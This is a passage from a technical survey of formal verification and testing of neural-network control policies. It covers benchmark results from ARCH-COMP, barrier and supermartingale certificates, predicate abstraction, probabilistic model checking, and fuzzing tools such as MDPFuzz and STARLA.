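| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

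These times were achieved by the tools' developers, who chose settings for each benchmark separately and had seen all 12 before. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same set a year earlier, with NNV as a fifth tool. The four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts in 2026. The clearest progress was in JuliaReach's speed, with its time on the double pendulum, for example, falling from 40 minutes to 14.

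The choice of tool can greatly affect what is proved about the quadrotor and how long the proof takes. The quadrotor's state has 12 variables, and its starting position and velocity can each vary by 0.4 in all three directions. The policy must bring it to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, over a run of 5 s. CORA proved this in about half a minute. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers reduced the variation from 0.4 to 0.004. This range is a hundred times smaller in each of six dimensions, so the proof covers a trillionth of the original set by volume.

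CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, was hard for most of the tools. Between 8 and 10 s after the start, the cart must be within 0.001 of the centre and the pole almost perfectly upright. The network acts every 0.02 s, so a run takes 500 calls, ten times as many as for the car. CORA found a proof in 227 s, but only from a starting set with each radius cut to 40% of the original, which leaves 2.6% of the volume across the four variables. The results table marks the benchmark as verified, with an asterisk, so it is worth checking the starting set behind any such entry.

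No tool has solved the docking benchmark, although its equations are linear and its network has only two hidden layers. One spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement, the only one of its kind in the competition. The starting set probably contributes. At its nearest corner, the speed limit is 0.403 and the starting speed can be as high as 0.396. The margin at the start is therefore less than 2%, so even a small over-approximation crosses the limit. JuliaReach's developers obtained a proof after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowered the top starting speed to 0.198.

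For an owner who can influence training, training the policy on sets of nearby states instead of single points is a better option than shrinking the starting set. In the navigation benchmark, where a robot must pass an obstacle and reach a goal, the organisers supplied one policy with standard training and another trained on sets. CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-trained policy, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces instead of 640. JuliaReach had no proof for the standard policy but produced one for the set-trained policy in under 8 s.

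### When the model decides the verdict

Two tools can correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same policy if they model the control loop differently. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the policy must bring a leaning pendulum to within 1 radian of upright by 0.5 s and keep it between that angle and upright until 1 s. The policy acts every 0.05 s and holds its action in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the requirement for this model. immrax supports only continuous control, and in its model a run from one corner of the starting set violates the requirement because the pendulum comes within 1 radian of upright only after 0.5 s.

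A model of a digital controller must hold each action for as long as the real controller does, because modelling the feedback as continuous can hide failures. Suppose x changes at a rate equal to the action u, and the policy sets u = −30x. With continuous feedback, x shrinks smoothly to zero. If the policy instead holds each action for 0.1 s, x changes by −3x in that time and ends at −2x. Each later action also reverses the sign of x and doubles its distance from zero, so the system diverges.

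Replacing the equations with step-by-step versions can also change the result. A common method multiplies the current rate of change by the length of the step, as in the unrolled query for the car earlier. A frictionless cart on a spring swings back and forth by the same amount forever. With steps of 0.1 s, the approximation makes each swing slightly larger, and after 20 s the cart swings 2.7 times as far. If the cart starts with swings of 0.9 and must stay within 2, a tool would report a violation that exists only in the approximation.

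Exact mathematics can't correct a wrong number in the equations, so the usual protection is to replace the number with a range. In the halving example, suppose the action might be up to 20% weaker or stronger than the policy commands. The next state is then between 0.4x and 0.6x, and after five steps x is at most 0.08 instead of 0.03. The system still settles, and the proof now covers every strength in that range, including one that varies from step to step.

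A tool's proof may not cover errors that vary over time. In the unicycle benchmark, JuliaReach's developers modelled the unknown error in the car's acceleration as a constant, so their proof doesn't cover an error that changes during the run.

### Certificates for runs of any length

Reachability analysis covers only a finite time horizon, and its errors tend to accumulate over time. A certificate avoids both problems by reducing a claim about whole runs to an inequality about one step.

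A barrier certificate proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions, where x⁺ is the state that follows x under the policy:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x⁺) ≤ 0.

If B(x) is at or below zero when a run starts, it can never rise above zero, so the run never becomes unsafe, however long it lasts. In the halving example, where runs start between −1 and 1 and every state beyond ±2 is unsafe, B(x) = x² − 1 meets all three conditions. The stopping-distance rule for the car works the same way.

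A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state. It is a continuous function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, with V(x⁺) lower than V(x) unless x is the target. For the halving system, V(x) = x² works, since each step divides it by four. Often V decreases only in part of the state space. The proof then covers a region of the form V(x) < c within that part, which no run can leave because V keeps falling.

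For continuous-time systems, the same conditions apply to the rate of change of B or V instead of its value at the next step.

The difficulty is finding a suitable function. For example, a system with two variables, in which the next x is 2y and the next y is 0, reaches zero within two steps from any starting point. Yet V = x² + y² fails as a certificate because it rises from 1 to 4 when the system moves from (0, 1) to (2, 0). The function x² + 5y² works for the same system, so a failed certificate is not evidence that the policy is unsafe.

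Researchers now often train a neural network to be the certificate. In the loop Abate describes, a learner trains the network on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it breaks the certificate's conditions. A verifier then uses the full model to search for a violating state that the samples missed. Any state it finds is added to the training data, and the loop repeats. Errors in training do not undermine the final proof, because the proof depends only on the verifier's result.

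*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that the learner can train the policy along with its certificate. Someone with a fixed policy has less freedom, because the certificate must fit that policy.

The verifier answers a single-call query on a combined network like those in the cersyve benchmark, which covers nine control tasks. Ladner and colleagues point out that each cersyve query spans the entire bounded state space, whereas queries in most other benchmarks cover a small region around a data point. The cersyve queries have to be this broad because each one settles every run at once, although the tool checks only one step from each state.

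LSNC-ReLU, another VNN-COMP benchmark, uses Lyapunov functions for a drone that moves in two dimensions. Each query tests whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a ring where c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The drone's real equations contain sines and cosines, but the benchmark's designers replaced them with a small ReLU network trained to approximate the drone's motion. The proofs that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found in 2026 therefore apply to the approximation and don't establish that the condition holds for the original equations or a physical drone.

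A bound on the approximation error would close part of this gap. Suppose the learned model's next state is never more than 0.01 from the true one, and V changes by at most 3 for each unit of change in the state. The error can then alter V by at most 0.03, so if V provably falls by more than 0.03 at each step in the model, it also falls at each step in the true system. Near the target, V is too close to zero to fall that far, so the most an owner could prove is that the drone gets close to the target and stays near it.

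Two papers from 2025 try to reduce the computation needed for the checking. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* applies the bounding method used in the leading network verifiers to barrier functions. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* moves the check to run time. A monitor predicts which region the system will enter next and verifies the certificate there. In a case study on a satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation. This avoids covering the whole state space in advance, but the operator learns of a flaw only when the system is about to reach it, so a safe response has to be available at that point.

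### Systems without usable equations

Every proof so far has relied on equations. For many robots, the owner has equations that the tools handle badly, or only a simulator.

Delay is the easiest complication to add to the model, and leaving it out can make an unstable system look stable. Suppose the next state is x + u and the policy sets u = −1.2x. From x = 1 the state moves to −0.2 and then to 0.04. If each action arrives one step late, the policy is responding to the previous state, and the sequence becomes 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, with swings that keep growing. An owner who knows the delay can model it by including the previous state as an extra variable. An unknown delay would need a separate case for each possible length.

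Friction and contact cause a different difficulty because they change the motion abruptly. Dry friction reverses direction the moment an object does, and a foot that hits the floor loses its downward speed almost instantly. A polynomial can't approximate such jumps closely. If a computed set contains some states in which the foot has landed and others in which it hasn't, the tool has to track the two groups separately, and each later step can split them again.

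A cruder approach treats friction as an unknown force within fixed limits. If friction can change an object's speed by up to 2 m/s each second, the tool allows for any change in that range. This is sound, but after one second the computed speed is uncertain by 2 m/s in each direction. It also leaves out the fact that friction always slows things down, and the system's safety may depend on that.

An owner who has only a simulator can fit a model to its output and verify the policy against that model. The proof then needs a bound on the difference between the model and the simulator. Suppose the state x is a single number between −1 and 1, and the owner compares the two at 201 points spaced 0.01 apart and finds a largest difference of 0.002. Every state is within 0.005 of a tested point. If the owner also knows that the difference can't change by more than 3 per unit of x, then it can't exceed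 0.002 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.017 anywhere.

This method works poorly for a real robot. The same spacing in six dimensions would take about 66 trillion comparisons. Contact also undermines the assumption about how fast the difference can change, because two almost identical states on either side of an impact can lead to quite different motion. The simulator is also an imperfect model of the real robot.

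*Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains a neural network on recorded runs of a discrete-time system, without using its equations, as a certificate that the system reaches a goal, avoids unsafe states, or both. Without a model, a verifier has nothing to search, so no one can rule out a state that breaks the certificate's conditions but doesn't appear in the recorded runs. Any guarantee therefore depends on how well those runs represent future ones. If a walking robot has been recorded only on dry floors, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover wet floors.

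## Environments with chance events and other agents

In VerticalCAS, the ARCH-COMP aircraft benchmark, the aircraft must be more than 100 ft above or below the intruder after each of the next ten seconds, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses. After an ordinary advisory to climb, for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3.

None of the 2026 results covers every choice the pilot could make. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA and CROWN-Reach ran the benchmark under both of the organisers' simplified rules. The pilot always picks the middle acceleration under the "middle" rule, and the one that takes the aircraft closer to the intruder under the "worst" rule. The two tools agreed on every case, and JuliaReach got the same results for the middle rule, the only one it ran.

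| Initial climb rate | Middle rule | Worst rule |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| −22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| −25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| −28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

At −22.5 ft/s, the verdict on the networks depends on the pilot. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, had already found a failing run from this climb rate. The networks advise a climb every second, the pilot accelerates at g/4, and the aircraft is too close after three seconds. The benchmark's equations give the following separations for a start 129 ft above the intruder, assuming the same advisory throughout:

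| Seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation at 7g/24 (ft) | 129 | 111.2 | 102.8 | 103.8 | 114.1 |
| Separation at g/4 (ft) | 129 | 110.5 | 100.1 | 97.7 | 103.4 |

The two accelerations differ by only 1.3 ft/s².

### Why the "worst" rule can miss the worst case

A violation under the "worst" rule is real, because every choice under the rule is one the pilot is allowed to make. A proof under the rule is weaker, because the rule uses only one-step lookahead.

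Suppose the aircraft starts with a vertical speed of −23 ft/s, and the networks issue a strengthened advisory if it is still descending faster than 14 ft/s after the first second. The 14 ft/s threshold is invented for this example, but the benchmark does allow only one acceleration, g/3, after a strengthened advisory to climb.

| Pilot's accelerations | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
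| g/4, then g/3 twice ("worst" rule) | 110.0 ft | 100.4 ft | 101.6 ft |
| 7g/24, then g/4 twice | 110.7 ft | 101.1 ft | 99.6 ft |

Under the "worst" rule, the pilot reacts weakly at first, receives the stronger advisory and stays just outside the forbidden zone. A pilot who reacts slightly better never receives that advisory and enters the zone. A tool that applies the rule would prove this system safe even though a permitted run enters the forbidden zone.

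### What a deterministic environment makes easier

A deterministic environment allows only one run from each starting state, so anyone can repeat a failure exactly. Fixing a simulator's random seed also makes its runs repeatable, but each seed covers only one sequence of events.

Without determinism, a user can ask for a worst-case answer from a nondeterministic model or for a probability of failure from a stochastic one, and the two can give very different impressions of the same policy. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the lead car brakes so hard that a crash follows, independently of the other steps. The chance of a crash within 1,000 steps is

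1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

For the cruise controller, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. A model in which the lead driver always brakes by the average amount contains no such event, so a verifier could prove the policy safe. A worst-case model includes the event, so a verifier would report a violation, even if the chance were 1 in 10 billion.

The 9.5% figure also assumes that braking at one step is independent of braking at the others. Suppose instead that one driver in 10,000 brakes this way at every step and the others never do. The chance of such braking at a randomly chosen step is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a crash within 1,000 steps behind one driver falls to 1 in 10,000. To represent this, a model has to include the type of driver in its state.

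### Following every sequence of choices

Akintunde and colleagues built a verifier that accounts for all of the pilot's choices. The user describes the environment with several piecewise-linear functions, each giving one possible next state. The tool can combine all sequences of choices into one large problem for a mixed-integer solver, or create a separate problem for each sequence. With three choices per second, six seconds give 729 separate problems. The tool can solve these in parallel and stop as soon as one yields a failing run.

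At −22.5 ft/s, the parallel version took 1.7 seconds to find the failure at the third second. Proofs took longer because the tool had to rule out every sequence. At −19.5 ft/s, the proof took 11 seconds for the third second and 13 minutes for the sixth. Solving a single large problem did worse on these proofs and hit the two-hour limit from the fourth second onwards. With tighter bounds, the group later extended the analysis to ten seconds and again found no violation at −19.5 ft/s.

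The same group's tool, by then called VenMAS, also took part in ARCH-COMP 2020. According to the competition report by Johnson and colleagues, it proved the cruise controller safe for all 50 steps in 29 seconds. The times aren't directly comparable because the networks, computers and models differ. But the lead car in that benchmark can brake in only one way, and the tool could cover many more steps when there were no pilot's choices to check.

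These proofs don't cover every acceleration a pilot could choose either. The original description of VerticalCAS allows any acceleration in a continuous range, which Akintunde and colleagues reduced to three values. Treating the acceleration as an unknown between g/4 and g/3 would cover the whole range, but the sets of reachable states would grow quickly. After three seconds, the slowest and fastest climbs are 12 ft apart, three times the width of the starting altitude range, and different parts of the set may receive different advisories.

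The tool's requirements are written in a branching-time logic, which can distinguish "on every run" from "on some run". For example, it can express "Whatever the pilot does in the next two seconds, there is still some way to be safe five seconds later". This requirement depends on which choices are still open after two seconds, so a single run can't show whether it holds. STL can't express it because STL formulas are evaluated on one run at a time.

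Every requirement in this logic covers a fixed number of steps. Akintunde and colleagues proved that without such a limit, no algorithm can always decide whether a system of this kind will eventually reach a target, even if its environment is deterministic. Such a system can imitate any computer program, because two of its state variables can store the contents of an unlimited memory in their digits, and the environment's rules can update them as the program runs. An algorithm that always decided this correctly could therefore also determine whether any program eventually stops, which is impossible. Tools can still succeed on particular systems, for instance by finding a certificate.

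### Grouping states to cover runs of any length

Predicate abstraction avoids listing sequences by grouping states. For example, a robot drives towards a wall on a slippery floor, and its state is the gap to the wall in whole metres, from 0 to 20. "Advance" moves it 1 m, or 2 m if it slides. "Dash" moves it between 12 and 15 m. The policy dashes only at a gap of exactly 15 m, which never came up in training. At every other gap, it advances if the gap is at least 3 m and stops if it is smaller. The robot starts 10 m from the wall, and a gap of 0 is a crash.

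The condition "gap = 0" divides the states into crashed and not crashed. A solver then checks whether the policy can move the robot from not crashed to crashed in a single step. It can, because a 15 m dash from a gap of 15 m ends at the wall. But this is a false alarm, since a robot that starts with a gap of 10 m never reaches a gap of 15 m.

Adding the condition "gap ≤ 10" separates gaps of 1 to 10 m from larger ones. Within this group, the policy advances only when the gap is 3 m or more, so at least 1 m remains even after a slide. No step leads out of the group, which proves the policy safe for runs of any length and any pattern of slides.

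Another possible outcome, such as a 3 m slide, adds one more check for each pair of groups. It doesn't multiply the number of sequences, because a group doesn't record how the robot reached it. But 20 conditions can produce up to about a million groups, and the solver may need to include the whole policy network in each check.

Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021) assumed deterministic transitions in the first version of their method, presented in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. They tested it on Racetrack, a grid game in which a car has to reach the finish without hitting a wall. They considered other agents an important source of nondeterminism and left them for future work.

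Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann removed this restriction in a later paper with the same title. They added uncertain outcomes to three more planning problems, involving stacked blocks, sliding tiles and deliveries. Their method could outperform both listing every state that the policy reaches and checking runs of a limited length. To make it practical, they had to avoid most of the exact checks. For example, the tool first ignores the policy and checks whether a step between two groups of states is possible. It also treats whole numbers as continuous so that Marabou, the neural-network verifier, can rule out many steps quickly.

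This version can count a policy as safe even if it gets stuck on its first move, because a run stops when the policy picks an action that the current state doesn't allow.

In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues verify policies that choose only among the allowed actions. They extended the experiments from whole-number to continuous states with a TurtleBot robot, and added a logistics problem based on moving aircraft parts at Airbus. For each problem, they trained sums of decision trees to imitate a neural policy. The trees were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the neural policy and could perform about as well, so they are an option when the network can be replaced.

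### Calculating the probability of failure

Predicate abstraction can show that a robot might crash, but it can't calculate how likely a crash is. That calculation requires a model with probabilities. If the environment is a Markov decision process, fixing the policy gives a Markov chain, in which each state has one probability distribution over the next states. Probabilistic model checking uses this chain to calculate how likely a run is to violate the requirement.

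Suppose a bolder robot advances from 2 m as well, stops at 1 m, never dashes, and slides with probability 0.1. Let p(n) be its probability of crashing from a gap of n metres. Then p(0) = 1 and p(1) = 0, and for larger gaps:

p(n) = 0.9 · p(n − 1) + 0.1 · p(n − 2)

This gives 10% from 2 m, 9% from 3 m and about 9.1% from 10 m. A robot that stops at 2 m never crashes.

If the environment has a finite number of states, the checker can run the policy once in each state without access to the policy's weights, but it needs the probability of every transition. A Racetrack map of 30 by 30 squares with 11 possible speeds in each direction has 108,900 states, which is manageable. Dividing each of the six state variables of the cruise-control benchmark into 100 values would give a trillion states.

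*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) handles continuous systems by grouping their states. The method needs the policy's weights, to work out which actions the network could choose in each group, and a model of the system that includes the probabilities of faults. It bounds the probability of safe operation over a fixed number of steps. In 2022, Bacci and Parker extended the approach to policies that choose their actions at random, using lower and upper bounds on the probability of each move between groups. Their experiments use small systems, such as a pendulum and a simplified cruise controller.

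Grouping can make the bound very loose. Suppose the tool puts the bolder robot's gaps of 2 and 3 m in one group. From 2 m, the robot crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise stops. From 3 m, it slides to 1 m and stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays in the group by moving to 2 m. Keeping only the ranges gives:

| Next | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 0.1 |
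| Stop at 1 m | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the group | 0 | 0.9 |

These ranges allow a robot that, at every step, crashes with probability 0.1, stops with probability 0.1 and stays in the group with probability 0.8. Its total probability of crashing is 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 50%, although no real starting gap in the group has a crash probability above 10%. Splitting the group fixes this but adds states.

### Estimating it from runs of the model

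Deep Statistical Model Checking, by Gros and colleagues, samples runs from the model, so it needs neither the groups nor the full calculation. In their Racetrack experiments, the method estimates the probability that a car reaches the finish from a given square when its chosen acceleration sometimes has no effect, as on a slippery road.

The number of runs needed depends on the required precision, not on the number of states. A model far too large for an exact calculation can therefore still be practical to analyze this way if each run is fast.

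The method also handles one starting state at a time. Vinzent and Hoffmann point out that a user has to list each starting state, which is impossible if the states form a continuous range. Choosing the start at random gives an average failure rate over all starts, which can hide a serious failure. If the car always crashes from one square in 1,000 and never from the others, the average is only 0.1%.

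### Certificates for random systems

Barrier certificates have a counterpart for systems with random events. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. To bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state, a user looks for a function V that meets three conditions, where x⁺ is the random next state:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x.
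- The expected value of V(x⁺) is at most V(x) for every safe state x.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the initial value of V. If V starts at 0.1 and can't rise on average, it can reach 1 in at most a tenth of runs. If more runs reached 1, the average would exceed 0.1, because V is never negative.

For the bolder robot, V can be 1 at the wall, 0 at a gap of 1 m and 0.1 everywhere else. Only three cases need checking:

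| Gap | V now | Expected V after the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| 3 m | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09 |
| 4 m or more | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The probability of a crash is therefore at most 10% from any larger gap. The exact calculation gave 9.1% from 10 m, but it worked through the gaps one by one.

As with other certificates, V is hard to find and to check over a continuous state space. A neural network can learn V in the learner-verifier loop that Abate describes, but the verifier has to bound an expected next value instead of a single one. Computing that bound requires the policy's weights, the system's equations and the distribution of the noise. The published neural examples include an inverted pendulum, which has only two state variables.

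The bound can also be useless for a system that never stops. Suppose x halves at each step, and the environment then adds noise from a normal distribution. However small the variance of the noise, a rare large value will eventually push x past any fixed limit. The probability of ever failing is therefore 1, and no certificate can prove a bound below that. A user has to limit the number of steps or end the run when the system reaches a goal.

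Randomness can also make a requirement easier to meet. Suppose a robot's gripper succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.9, and the robot keeps trying. In a worst-case model, "the robot eventually picks up the object" is false, because the gripper fails every time in one possible run. In the stochastic model, ten failures in a row have a probability of 1 in 10 billion, and endless failure has a probability of zero. A supermartingale that decreases on average by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its goal can prove that the system reaches it with probability 1.

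*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) lists certificates that give lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal, staying safe, doing both, or eventually staying in a region permanently. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cover ω-regular properties, a broad class that includes requirements about endless runs, such as "the robot returns to its charger again and again".

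These results are still mostly theoretical for trained policies. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* notes that neural-network methods can find certificates for simpler requirements, such as reaching a goal while avoiding hazards, but that no data-driven method yet exists for ω-regular ones. It suggests getting these certificates from reinforcement learning, which often trains a value function alongside the policy to estimate future reward. With a suitable reward, the value function of a policy that meets the requirement contains a certificate. But a trained value function is only an approximation, so a verifier would still have to check the certificate's conditions.

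### When a bounded disturbance is enough

Most closed-loop tools already accept unknown disturbances within fixed limits. An engineer can reasonably use these tools without modelling probabilities if the real disturbances stay within the limits and the policy can handle all of them. In the halving system, an error of at most 0.01 per step can never push x more than 0.02 from where it would otherwise be. This holds for every distribution of errors within the limits, even if the errors depend on one another, so the proof requires no probability estimates and is stronger than any bound on the probability of failure.

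The approach stops being useful when the limits allow events that no policy can handle safely. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 5 m only if it travels below 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). If the model allows a pedestrian to step out 5 m ahead at any moment, every policy that drives faster than this fails. If the pedestrian can appear at any distance, every policy that moves the car fails. A careful policy and a reckless one then get the same verdict, even though the reckless one may be a thousand times more likely to hit someone.

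Narrowing the limits until the proof succeeds leaves out the dangerous events, but a user can calculate how likely those events are. Suppose wind gusts follow a normal distribution, and a tool proves the policy safe for gusts of up to four standard deviations. A larger gust has a probability of about 0.0063% at each step, so the probability of at least one over 1,000 steps, and therefore of failure, is at most about 6.3%. A proof that covers six standard deviations would reduce this bound to about two in a million. The calculation doesn't require the gusts to be independent, but it does require a good estimate of how often extreme gusts occur, and there is the least data on those.

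### Other drivers and unknown probabilities

A user who knows only a range for a probability can combine the two kinds of model. Suppose the bolder robot slides with a probability between 5% and 20%, which may change from place to place. Using 20% everywhere gives a crash probability of 16.7% from 10 m, but the true worst case is 19.2%. In that case, the probability is 20% at 2 m, where a slide causes a crash, but only 5% at 3 m, where a slide would carry the robot safely past the 2 m mark. A checker can find this combination by choosing, in each state, the probability that makes an eventual crash most likely. As with the VerticalCAS pilot, assuming the worst immediate conditions at every step can underestimate the overall risk.

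When the environment includes other people, the probabilities of their actions may depend on the policy. Suppose an engineer records how often drivers cut in front of a car that keeps a 30 m gap, then uses that rate to check a new policy that keeps 60 m. The larger gap may lead more drivers to cut in, in which case even an exact calculation with the old rate would underestimate how often the new policy has to react. The engineer could let the rate depend on the gap, if there are enough recordings at different distances, or leave the drivers' choice open at each step and accept a worst-case answer.

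## Testing a policy when proof is out of reach

An owner who has neither the policy's weights nor the system's equations can still test the policy by running it. Most testing tools need only a way to start a simulator in a chosen state, let the policy act and record the run. The policy can be any size, and the simulator can include friction, contact and other drivers. But the tester has to trust that the simulator resembles the real system, that the chosen starting states resemble those the policy will meet, and that the oracle correctly identifies failures.

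A test case for a policy is usually a start state or scenario, not a single input. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) explain in *MDPFuzz* that changing a frame in the middle of a drive can produce a sequence that couldn't happen, such as a lorry appearing between two camera images. If the tester changes only the start, the simulator produces the rest of the sequence.

The tester chooses a starting state, runs the policy and applies the oracle. Random testing picks the next starting state without using the result, while search-based tools use it to look for worse cases.

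### How MDPFuzz searches

MDPFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that makes small random changes to test cases and keeps the promising ones. It works as follows:

1. Draw start states at random to form a pool, and run the policy from each.
2. Run the policy again from a slightly altered copy of each start. The change in total reward, divided by the size of the alteration, is the start's sensitivity.
3. Pick a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
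4. Alter it at random, check that the new start is valid, and run the policy.
5. If the run crashes, record the start. Otherwise, add it to the pool if it earned less reward than the start it came from, or if its sequence of states is unlike earlier ones.
6. Return to step 3 until time runs out.

If three starts have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, the tool picks the first one 60% of the time. Suppose that start puts the cruise-control car 90 m behind the lead car and earns a reward of 100. An altered start at 84 m that earns 92 joins the pool, and the tool can then alter it further. The search therefore drifts towards low rewards, which helps only if low rewards lie near crashes.

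To judge whether a run is new, the tool fits one statistical model to single states and another to pairs of consecutive states. It combines them into a density for the whole run:

p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

A low density means the run is unlike earlier ones. Computing the density took 0.25 seconds per run on a driving task, while comparing a run with 3,000 stored runs took 157 seconds.

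Pang and colleagues tested five policies for 12 hours each, after two hours of random sampling. The table gives averages over three repetitions. CARLA is a driving simulator, and Coop Navi is a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding.

| Task | Altered starts tested | Crashes found |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, policy trained by reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
| CARLA, policy trained to imitate an expert | 3,167 | 88 |
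| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 161,543 | 136 |
| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 81 |
| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot | 6,602 | 124 |

Dividing crashes by tests doesn't give a policy's failure rate, because the tool searches for crashes. For the first policy, almost 5% of the tool's tests ended in a crash, but the two hours of random sampling produced only one crash.

The recorded crashes can also help repair a policy. Pang and colleagues labelled the failing ACAS Xu runs with better advisories and retrained the networks on these runs and ordinary ones. A new 12-hour search then found 29 crashes, down from 139, and the average reward on 3,000 ordinary starting states didn't fall.

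### A replication with a random baseline

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more crashes when it favoured new sequences of states. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reached the opposite conclusion.

Mazouni and Gotlieb first found bugs in the published code. In Coop Navi, the pool stored the last state of each run instead of the first, so new tests could begin at or near the end of a run. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of the alterations changed nothing. Code for the simpler fuzzer, which ignores novelty, existed for only one task, and it still spent time calculating novelty. With the bugs fixed, the simpler fuzzer found more crashes on three of the four tasks they reproduced. They suspect that the unneeded novelty calculation had slowed the simpler fuzzer down in the original comparison.

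They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and compared them with random testing on seven tasks. Each method ran 5,000 tests per task, so speed no longer affected how many failures it found. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six tasks. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on every task, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more in CARLA. Calculating novelty also more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, and no setting they tried made it worthwhile.

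On the remaining task, Lunar Lander, all three methods did equally well. The policy lands a spacecraft and fails from about 0.5% of starts. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran it from four million evenly spaced starts and found that the failures were clustered. This should have favoured a search that moves towards bad regions, and they couldn't explain why it didn't. This is only one task, but it had the rarest failures of the seven, and rare failures are the main reason to use a guided search.

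### Combining runs with a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm creates new test cases by combining parts of old ones and altering them. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) applies this to whole runs. Its tool, STARLA, keeps a population of runs and favours those with a low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, or actions that the policy barely preferred to the alternatives.

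Searching only for low rewards would be a poor way to find failures. A car that ignores a stop sign arrives earlier and may earn more reward, so the search would move away from this failure. STARLA predicts failures by grouping similar states and training a classifier on which groups a run visits. The classifier doesn't use the order of the visits, so it can't distinguish braking after a warning from braking before it if the two runs visit the same groups.

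Two states belong to the same group if, for each action, the policy's scores in both states fall into the same interval. With intervals of width 1, a state with scores of 4.2 and 7.9 belongs with one that has scores of 4.6 and 7.3, but not with one that has scores of 4.2 and 8.1. To combine two runs, STARLA cuts one at a random state, finds a state from the same group in the other, and joins the first part of one run to the last part of the other.

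The joined run may be impossible. A car 40 m behind another at 20 m/s might get the same scores as a car 60 m behind at 30 m/s, but no car can jump from one state to the other. Mazouni and colleagues point out that STARLA checks a joined run against the policy's real behaviour only at the end, so it can waste computation on runs that never happen.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on two small, standard control problems, Cart-Pole and Mountain Car, where it found significantly more failures than random testing with the same number of runs. STARLA accepts environments with randomness, but the policy must be deterministic and choose from a fixed list of actions. Its developers describe it as needing only the training data, but its grouping of states also uses the policy's score for every action, which a sealed product may not expose.

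When each simulation is slow, a tester can train a faster model to predict the results and simulate only the most promising cases. Mazouni and colleagues describe a tool by Haq and colleagues that combines this approach with a genetic algorithm.

### Searching over chance events

Some tools change the surroundings during a run. DeepCollision trains a second agent to alter traffic and weather, and rewards it when the tested car comes within an unsafe distance of an obstacle. This search can find many collisions, but some may depend on a series of events that would almost never occur.

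Adaptive stress testing, first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most likely failure instead. At each step, a search program picks the chance events, such as a gust, a sensor error or the lead driver's braking, and the simulator continues from there. The program's score for a run is the sum of the logarithms of the events' probabilities, plus a large bonus if the run fails. A run that doesn't fail loses more points the further it stayed from failure, which guides the search toward failures. The search usually uses reinforcement learning or a tree search like those used in board games.

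Suppose a lead driver brakes gently with probability 0.9 at each step, firmly with probability 0.09 and hard with probability 0.01. Three sequences of five steps make the following car fail:

| Lead driver's braking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Hard five times | 1 in 10 billion |
| Firm three times, then gentle twice | 0.06% |
| Hard once, then gentle four times | 0.66% |

A tool that accepts any failure could return the first sequence. Adaptive stress testing scores the last sequence highest, and an engineer would want to fix that failure first.

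The probability of the most likely failure isn't the overall failure rate. If one hard braking at any of the five steps causes a failure, the five possible sequences have a combined probability of about 3.3%, five times that of any one of them. The ranking also depends on the assumed probabilities. If real drivers brake hard more often in traffic jams, a model that uses 1% everywhere will rank the failures wrongly.

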